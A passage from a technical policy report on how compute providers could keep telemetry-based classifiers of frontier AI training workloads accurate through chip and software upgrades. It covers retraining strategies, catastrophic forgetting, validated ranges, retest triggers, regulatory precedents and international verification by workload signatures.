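| Never update | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Retrain every period on recent data | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Retrain only after a fall in accuracy | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Train one forest per period and combine them | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Update one forest continuously | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

On all three datasets, retraining the model from scratch was better than never updating it. Retraining only when a statistical test (STEPD) found a significant fall in accuracy worked equally well on these datasets. Retraining when another drift detector, PERM, signalled a change did no better than never updating on the Backblaze data, so the choice of detector matters.

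The combined forests did best on the Alibaba data. This strategy gives each period's forest a weight of 0.25 minus its mean squared error on the newest data, and drops any forest whose weight is negative. A forest from an earlier period can therefore regain influence if old conditions return. However, classification is slower because every forest has to process each new job.

Lyu and colleagues' abstract includes continuous updating among the strategies that outperform a model that never changes. With forests, this was true only on the disk data. On both job clusters, the continuously updated forest was clearly worse than one that was never updated. Part of the gap may come from the algorithm, since a forest that learns one example at a time has to grow its trees differently.

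These figures exclude errors from an outdated threshold, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The strategies also relied on labels that a compute provider wouldn't have for workload classes. A job's failure is recorded automatically when it ends, so the researchers could train on every past case and measure each fall in accuracy directly. A provider would have to use reference runs or the label-free checks described earlier to decide when to retrain.

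Karimi and colleagues' results on Summit give a rough idea of when retraining becomes worthwhile. Trained on six months of data, their closed-set classifier was 90% accurate over the next week but 64% accurate over the next three months. The decline was not always steady; with nine months of training data, accuracy was slightly lower over the first week (87%) than over the whole first month.

### Forgetting on the Cori supercomputer

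Incremental updating can also cause catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights. If the provider continues training it only on new data, the weights change to fit that data, and nothing in the training preserves the network's answers on older data.

The Cori study by Sinurat and colleagues, described earlier, measured this across two software upgrades. Its neural network predicted which of ten bands storage speed would fall into, using readings such as processor load on the storage servers, how full the disks were and how many jobs were running at once. The researchers trained it on the three periods in order and tested seven ways of updating it. They compared these methods on average accuracy across all the periods seen so far and on forgetting, which is the average loss of accuracy on earlier periods.

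| Method | Average accuracy after period 1 | After period 2 | After period 3 | Forgetting after period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain updating | 0.589 | 0.521 | 0.367 | 0.531 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 0.589 | 0.511 | 0.338 | 0.503 |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 0.589 | 0.546 | 0.370 | 0.526 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 0.589 | 0.521 | 0.367 | 0.531 |
| A-GEM | 0.589 | 0.515 | 0.395 | 0.489 |
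| GSS Greedy | 0.521 | 0.734 | 0.619 | 0.197 |
| GDumb | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.623 | −0.027 |

GDumb, short for "greedy sampler and dumb learner", is the simplest of the alternatives. It stores a limited number of examples, 5,000 in this study. *FETCH* (2024) explains that GDumb keeps the classes in the store balanced and, when the store is full, makes room by removing examples from the largest class. After each change, it trains a new model from scratch on the store alone. Its final average was 1.7 times that of plain updating, which the abstract of the Cori study rounds up to a twofold improvement.

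The methods that failed constrain training to preserve what the network has already learned. Elastic Weight Consolidation and Synaptic Intelligence penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier periods. Learning without Forgetting trains the network to keep reproducing its earlier outputs. A-GEM adjusts each update to avoid increasing the error on stored examples.

Sinurat and colleagues attribute the failures to the kind of shift. Researchers developed these methods mostly for networks that learn new classes one after another, where old and new knowledge can coexist. On Cori, the upgrades changed the speed that corresponded to the same readings. The network did not receive the software version when making predictions, so if it kept the old answer for a reading, it got the new one wrong.

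The settings probably contributed too. Learning without Forgetting matched plain updating to three decimal places in every period, so it apparently had no effect. A-GEM was set to store two examples per period, compared with 5,000 in total for GDumb and GSS Greedy, which picks varied examples. The researchers had not yet tuned any of the methods.

GDumb's advantage also depends on how much the operator still needs accuracy on the earlier periods. If the two measures follow their usual definitions, plain updating was about 81% accurate on the newest period and 15% on the earlier two, while GDumb was about 61% and 63% accurate. The 15% is little better than picking one of the ten bands at random. Plain updating would still have been better for an operator who had upgraded every machine and would never go back.

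Research on data streams often aims for accuracy only on current data. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) describes stream learners as designed only for current conditions, and *AdaptLSTM* (2026), which forecasts the load on cloud servers, explicitly aims for accuracy on the present task rather than preserving it on earlier ones. A compute provider usually needs accuracy under both old and new conditions, because old chips stay in service beside new ones and customers upgrade their software at different times.

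Some researchers question whether GDumb counts as continual learning. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) observes that it carries nothing over from one model to the next, which reduces the problem to choosing what to store. *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) objects that it must retrain for every new task. These objections matter for large networks, but a random forest trained on a few thousand runs should retrain in minutes. The raw data also takes little storage, since 5,000 windows of 270 readings occupy 5.4 megabytes at four bytes per number. FETCH notes that licensing and privacy can rule out keeping raw data, and similar limits may apply to customers' telemetry.

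A provider that adopts this approach should balance the store by chip and software version as well as by class. The share of training workloads in the store will then be artificial, so the scores will need the prevalence correction described above.

The Cori results are evidence that protecting old weights can fail when P(y|x) changes. They do not reliably indicate how much accuracy a workload classifier would lose, because they cover only eight applications and two upgrades, and the task was quite different from workload classification. The method also depended on upgrade dates that the researchers had to collect by hand.

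### Retraining with software information

*Classification of HPC Job Power Consumption Using a Rich Feature Set* (2025), a study from the US energy laboratory NREL, had better results on a much larger dataset. It classified 1.5 million jobs run on one supercomputer over nine months as high or low power consumers. Overall accuracy was 89%, and individual models trained and tested over time had a median accuracy of 97%.

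The inputs partly explain the difference from Cori. The NREL researchers extracted the main software, loaded modules and software environment from each job's script, which is the kind of information the Cori network lacked. The task was also easier, with two classes instead of ten. And because 97% is a median, half of the models could have scored well below it, including any tested just after an upgrade.

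A commercial provider usually can't read its customers' scripts. It also lacks the automatic supply of correct answers common to this research. Supercomputer operators can measure a job's power or storage speed, and AdaptLSTM can compare each forecast with the load that follows. None of these studies updated a classifier that separates training from inference, where each label takes money or a customer's time.

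### One classifier or several

If the provider knows each workload's chip and software version, it can avoid the conflict on Cori by giving the classifier that information or by building a separate classifier for each configuration. With separate classifiers, an update to one can't damage the others. But 1,000 labelled runs spread evenly over 20 configurations leave only 50 for each classifier, and it doesn't learn from the other runs even though configurations often have a lot in common.

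Pooling training data can make better use of scarce labels. In *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances*, a single model trained on all the workloads had the lowest error, although it predicted power draw rather than classifying workloads.

A compromise is to train one classifier on all the data and give each configuration its own threshold, which takes only a few dozen labels to set. This works if the change has moved all the scores up or down but training workloads still score higher than inference workloads. No threshold will help if that order has reversed, as it might for RL systems in which the chips that update the model draw less power than the chips that generate its outputs.

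### What an update can break

Retraining copies any mistakes in the new labels. Random mistakes do limited harm in a simple case. If 5% of each class on the new chip had the wrong label, the two averages would move towards each other by the same amount and the halfway point would stay at 700 W. Mistakes that all go one way do more harm. If customers declared a fifth of inference workloads as training, the halfway point would fall to 677 W and the false-positive rate would rise from 2.3% to 4.8%. A test using the same declarations would miss the problem, so the test labels should come from another source, such as reference workloads.

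The classifier's own answers are the riskiest labels to retrain on, though they are plentiful and take no extra work to collect. After the chip upgrade, 80% of inference workloads would be labeled "training" in the new training data, so retraining would reinforce the error.

An update can also fit the newest chip too closely. Suppose the provider retrains the power rule only on workloads from the new chip and uses the new 700 W threshold everywhere. The rule would work well on the new chip but miss 98% of training runs on the old one. Before approving an update, the provider should therefore test it on every configuration still in service.

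Even a good update to a classifier makes its results harder to compare over time. Suppose the old version flagged 140 of 1,000 workloads in May and the new version flags 110 of 1,000 in June. The drop could mean less training or fewer false alarms. Running the old version on June's telemetry would help separate these explanations. If it flags 138, the update accounts for nearly all of the drop.

June's version of the classifier might not flag a customer whom the provider reported in May, or the customer's score might be lower only because the provider corrected for a new prevalence. To explain such a difference later, the provider needs to keep each decision's telemetry, uncorrected score, threshold and assumed prevalence, along with a working copy of the classifier version it used.

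## Running a monitoring process

Heim and colleagues outline a four-step process for classifying frontier AI workloads. The provider lists its hardware configurations suited to frontier training, collects labelled telemetry on each, and uses that data to set thresholds or train a classifier. In the fourth step, the provider verifies the identity of any customer who wants a listed configuration, asks what the customer will use it for, and checks the answer against the classifier's results. Staff follow up where useful, especially when the classifier's confidence is low.

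The four steps don't include returning to collect new data when a chip or driver changes. Low confidence is a poor warning sign because a classifier can be confidently wrong after an upgrade. Heim and colleagues say elsewhere that providers must keep their classifiers up to date, but the steps don't cover when to update, who decides, or how far to trust the classifier in the meantime.

### The validated range

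A classifier's validated range is the set of conditions under which the provider has tested it on workloads of known class and found its error rates acceptable. The provider can keep this as a list of combinations of chip, software and workload, as in this invented extract:

| Chip | Driver | Software | Workload | Latest test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | Framework 3 | Full training | 1 miss in 100 | Validated |
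| A | 13 | Framework 3 | Full training | None | Untested |
| B | 12 | Framework 3 | Low-rank fine-tuning | 7 misses in 100 | Failed |
| B | 12 | Serving system 2 | Prefill only | 4 wrong flags in 200 | Validated |

The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Four chips, five drivers, six frameworks and ten kinds of workload make 1,200 combinations, and ten runs of each would take 12,000 runs. Software testers often compromise by covering every pair of values, such as each driver with each framework. Here, 60 well-chosen combinations cover every pair, which reduces the total to 600 runs. This would reveal a failure that occurs whenever a certain chip runs a certain framework, but it could miss one that also requires a particular driver. The provider should therefore record which combinations it tested and which it only inferred.

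The provider can fill gaps in its knowledge by using a declaration form to ask customers for their framework and training method. If a customer leaves those questions blank, it is safest to treat the workload as outside the validated range.

Outside that range, a person should review the workload before anyone acts on the classifier's output. The reviewer can begin by estimating how much computation the customer could have used, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. For example, 2,000 chips that each perform up to 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second can perform at most 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 30 days. If a rule covers only training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the workload used no other chips, the reviewer can close the case without identifying the workload.

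This filter reduces the time spent on manual review. If 400 workloads a month fell outside the validated range and each review took three hours, the provider would need 1,200 hours of review a month, or about eight full-time reviewers. If only 20 of them were large enough to matter, the filter would cut this to 60 hours.

### When to retest

Some events should trigger a new test even if the classifier seems to be working well.

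| Event | Who watches for it | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New chip | Hardware team | Every kind of workload on that chip |
| Major driver or monitoring-tool release | Operations team | Fixed programs before and after, then reference runs on each chip |
| Major framework or serving-system release | Classifier team | Common kinds of training and inference on the new version |
| Newly published training method | Classifier team | Reference runs that use the method |
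| New legal definition of training | Compliance team | Existing reference runs with corrected labels |
| New version of the classifier | Test team | Every configuration still in service |

Version numbers don't reliably indicate which driver releases are major, as the 2023 change in how Nvidia's driver averaged power readings shows. A provider should therefore run its fixed programs after every driver release, and run the larger test only if the scores change. Because the provider installs drivers itself, it can try a new one on a few machines and delay installing it on the rest if the scores change.

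Researchers publish many more training methods than customers adopt, so testing all of them would waste effort. A practical time to test a method is when a widely used framework adds support for it, because customers can then use it without writing their own code. Large developers may adopt a method earlier, so a declaration that mentions an unfamiliar one should also trigger a test. A full retest every six months would catch changes that nobody announced.

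### Routine checks and alarms

Between these events, the provider can run drift tests on the classifier's scores every week and a few reference workloads every day. It should decide in advance how to respond to an alarm, because a team under pressure may otherwise find reasons to ignore it. The limits in this table are illustrative and cover only missed training runs, so the provider also needs to set separate limits for wrong flags.

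| Level | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A drift test on unlabelled data raises an alarm | The classifier team looks for a cause and labels some of the newest-looking workloads within a week. The classifier stays in use. |
| Warning | The classifier misses two of ten reference training runs on one configuration | The test team runs 100 more within three days. Staff check the configuration's results before acting on them. |
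| Suspension | The classifier misses four or more of those 100 runs | The configuration leaves the validated range, and staff review its large workloads. The provider tells the regulator which earlier results are in doubt. |

A drift alarm alone shouldn't suspend the classifier, because many shifts are harmless. Reference runs that the classifier misclassifies are direct evidence of error and shouldn't be dismissed just because no drift alarm has gone off.

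A suspension also casts doubt on past results. If a configuration passed its test on 1 March and failed on 1 June, any result in between could be wrong. The provider can recheck those results by running the corrected classifier on stored telemetry. Recording nine signals per chip every second from 10,000 chips takes about 2.8 terabytes over 90 days, at four bytes per reading, so storage cost is a minor obstacle, though customers' objections to the provider keeping the data may be a bigger one.

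### Version records and a separate test set

Besides recording individual decisions, as described earlier, the provider needs to record each classifier version's training data, features, validated range, test results and dates in service, and who approved it. If a customer disputes a flag, an investigator can then check whether the version that produced it had passed a test on the customer's configuration.

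The people who build the classifier shouldn't have access to the final test set. Suppose they test 20 versions, each with a true recall of 95%, on the same 100 training runs. If the versions' errors were independent, there would be a 92% chance that at least one version scored 98% or higher by luck. The builders could choose that version in good faith and expect it to miss at most 2% of training runs, when it would actually miss about 5%.

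A separate test team can prevent builders from tuning the classifier to the test runs by keeping those runs secret and telling the builders only which configurations passed. Even these results reveal some information, so the team should replace the runs after several attempts. A test set collected in 2024 contains no runs on a chip from 2026, so the test team has to respond to the same events as the builders. It should also write its own reference programs, because a classifier tends to score well on programs it has already seen on another chip.

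### Precedents for changing a model under supervision

A regulator that relies on a provider's classifier has to decide how much control to keep over updates. Approving each one would be slow, but if the provider could change anything at any time, the regulator wouldn't know what it was relying on.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the same problem with medical devices that use AI. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe future changes when it first applies to sell a device. The plan covers the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application (Brown and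 Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA still listed the guidance as final in February 2026.

A similar plan for a workload classifier could let the provider add a chip, retrain on new examples or move a threshold if the new version passed agreed tests. A new definition of training would still need the regulator's approval. Unlike a device manufacturer, which chooses most of its own changes, the provider would mostly be responding to changes made by chipmakers, software developers and AI researchers. The plan would therefore have to describe kinds of change without naming the products involved.

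Banks offer a precedent for record-keeping. On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of banks' models with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A summary by the consultancy Patomak, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, lists the guidance's pillars as model development, validation, monitoring, inventory and governance. The guidance covers AI models other than generative and agentic ones, so it would apply to a random forest used by a bank. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reported that the regulators were planning a request for information on generative and agentic AI.

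The new bank guidance is a weaker precedent for enforcement. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators as saying that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". A compute provider may be reluctant to suspend its own classifier and pay for manual review, so at least the test limits and the duty to report a suspension would probably need to be legally binding.

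The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published work on monitoring AI systems after release, but it doesn't provide a ready-made procedure. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) identifies gaps, barriers and open questions, based on a literature review and three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in 2025. The paper reports that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring methods.

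### Example: a new accelerator

Suppose a provider is about to install 20,000 units of a new chip. It has already agreed a change plan with its regulator that lets the provider itself approve a new version of the classifier if, on every configuration, the version misses at most 3 of 100 training runs and wrongly flags at most 12 of 200 other workloads. The table illustrates the process with invented results.

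| Week | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardware team | Receives 64 early chips, lists the model as untested and checks what each counter measures |
| 2 | Test team | Tests the current classifier, version 7, which misses 2 of 100 training runs and wrongly flags 46 of 200 other workloads |
| 3 | Review team | Begins manual review as customers arrive, and asks the five largest of the first 30 for declarations |
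| 3–5 | Classifier team | Runs 400 workloads of its own on the new chip, then retrains on old and new data to produce version 8 |
| 6 | Test team | Finds that version 8 passes on the new chip, with 1 miss and 5 wrong flags, but wrongly flags 19 of 200 workloads on an older chip |
| 7–8 | Classifier team, then test team | The classifier team adds examples from the older chip to produce version 9, which passes everywhere on fresh test runs |
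| 9–10 | Operations team | Runs version 9 alongside version 7 on customers' telemetry, without acting on its results |
| 11 | Head of compliance | Approves version 9 and notifies the regulator |

Version 7 caught 98% of training runs on the new chip, so it would have passed a test that used only training runs. The test team found its 23% false-positive rate only because they also ran other workloads. Version 8 corrected this but made more errors on an older chip.

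In weeks 9 and 10, the two versions disagree on 40 customer workloads, and the review team investigates all of them. The results can't establish version 9's accuracy, because they leave out workloads that both versions misclassified. But the team may find kinds of customer software missing from the reference runs.

The head of compliance should approve version 9 only for conditions like those in the tests. One miss in 100 runs is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4.7%. No reference run used more than 64 chips, so the tests provide no direct evidence about the jobs that matter most to the regulator, which use thousands. Staff should keep reviewing those jobs until the provider has checked the classifier against several large training runs that customers have declared.

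Once approved, version 9 can process the telemetry the provider stored during the weeks of manual review. A 90-day training run that began in week 3 would still be in progress. If the new chip had lacked some of the old counters and the classifier team had needed to redesign the features, the change might have fallen outside the plan. The regulator would then have had to approve the new version before the provider could use it.

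### Who could run the process

Different organisations could run all or part of this process.

| Who runs it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each provider | Already has the telemetry, the chips and contact with customers | Judges its own work |
| Providers jointly | Can pool varied reference runs and share the cost | Competitors must cooperate, and one mistake can affect them all |
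| Regulator | Is independent of the providers | Needs engineers and early access to new chips |
| International inspector | Can give other states a reason to trust the results | Lacks much of the necessary equipment and access |

Leaving everything to individual providers would be easiest, but Ansari points out that each provider's records cover only its own machines. Ansari also considers workload classification deployable today only where providers cooperate. Giving a regulator an active role would change current practice. The EU, the UK and the US under its former executive order have all relied on developers to report their own compute figures, and none has an independent technical method for checking them.

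Providers can share reference runs more easily than customer telemetry, because the runs contain no customer's work. If five providers each ran 200 different workloads on a new chip and shared the results, each would have 1,000 examples. Each would still need a small local test, since drivers and settings vary between sites. A mistake in a shared classifier would affect all five providers, whereas disagreements between separate classifiers might reveal it.

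For domestic rules, splitting the work looks better than giving it all to one organisation. The providers could build the classifiers and run the daily checks, while the regulator or an independent laboratory could set the limits and keep the test set. The outside body would need access to the chips and the classifier, but not to customers' telemetry.

The regulator doesn't need to receive every measurement. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They warn that even metadata can expose details of a customer's data, and recommend that providers explain in their terms of service how they collect, store and use it. For a classifier, those terms should also say whether the provider may retrain on the customer's telemetry and how long it will keep that data.

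Sharing data across borders is harder. The EU's highest court has struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues propose that a US provider could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which might then share some information with the United States. They also suggest an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. This body could also set common test limits, so that a provider with data centres in several countries wouldn't need a different classifier for each.

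### When the provider is also the developer

Heim and colleagues argue that an AI developer and its compute provider have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports when they are part of the same company, as at Google, or have close financial ties, as OpenAI has with Microsoft and Anthropic has with Amazon. They reason that both sides benefit from fast AI development.

A firm that monitors its own workloads has a conflict of interest, even if it is honest. Its staff decide whether a software release is major enough for a retest, whether a failed run was a fluke, and when to suspend the classifier, and each decision can delay the firm's own projects. But a firm that runs its own models also knows the true class of nearly every workload, so it has better labels than an independent provider could collect. Outsiders would want to verify a sample of those labels, for example by re-running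 parts of the workloads.

Heim and colleagues recommend additional external scrutiny of these firms, a whistleblower scheme and, in the longer term, independence rules that regulators could tie to operating licences. An outside test team would address the narrower problem of a firm approving its own classifier. Spot checks could then show whether the firm was using the approved version.

For agreements between states, Baker and colleagues describe sensors that both sides have inspected and small, physically secure computing clusters for analysing the data confidentially. They recommend pilot programmes because many of these technologies don't exist yet or haven't been thoroughly tested. To limit abuse, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Their working paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and they don't say how often a new chip would require both sides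 to inspect new sensors or software. If each inspection took months, the classifier could be out of date for much of a chip's first year.

### Matching activity to approved signatures

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors use telemetry to check whether each workload matches an activity they have already approved, instead of deciding whether it is training or inference.

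A data centre's operator first runs a common, permitted workload, such as inference with an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B on 128 H100s. While it runs, inspectors read the code to confirm what it is, and they record power draw, network traffic and similar measurements. They use the recordings to train a classifier that recognises the workload's signature. After that, they monitor only the measurements. If these no longer match an approved signature, the inspectors may need to read the code again to find out whether the operator has broken the agreement or merely changed its software.

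After an upgrade, a classifier that has to choose between training and inference may give the wrong answer without anyone noticing. If workloads are instead compared with signatures, an upgrade is more likely to cause a mismatch, which prompts a review. But harmless upgrades would prompt reviews too, and every review could require access to confidential code.

Suppose an operator serves ten models in three number formats on four kinds of chip, and each combination has its own signature. Inspectors would need 120 signatures, and a fifth kind of chip would add 30. A driver update that changed the power readings on every chip could invalidate all the signatures. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors would generally need access to code whenever a new type of workload with a unique signature appeared.

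The number of reviews depends on how broad each signature is. Scher and Thiergart think the same model might have similar signatures on 16 chips and on 128, but they leave the question to future research. Broader signatures would stay valid through more upgrades but would also be more likely to match a different activity. For inference, a narrow signature might not stay valid for even a day, because the power trace depends heavily on when users send requests. Inspectors would need recordings from both quiet and busy periods.

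Scher and Thiergart suggest ways to limit what inspectors learn. Measurements of a running model should look much the same whatever its users ask about, so the operator could run harmless data while the inspectors read the code. The inspectors might also have to live on site and have limited contact with their home country until the secrets they had seen were out of date. Frequent upgrades would make this harder to sustain, since each could expose the inspectors to newer secrets.

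Scher and Thiergart rate the approach as highly feasible and expect it to take less than two years to develop, but they present no test of signatures before and after an upgrade. Their estimates rest partly on earlier classification studies, including one by Karimi and colleagues in which a closed-set classifier on Summit lost much of its accuracy within months. Signatures might go out of date just as quickly. Scher and Thiergart describe classification from chip-level measurements as specific to the current way of developing AI. They expect partial re-execution and code inspections to remain useful after a larger change, so inspectors who relied on signatures would need one of those methods as a backup.
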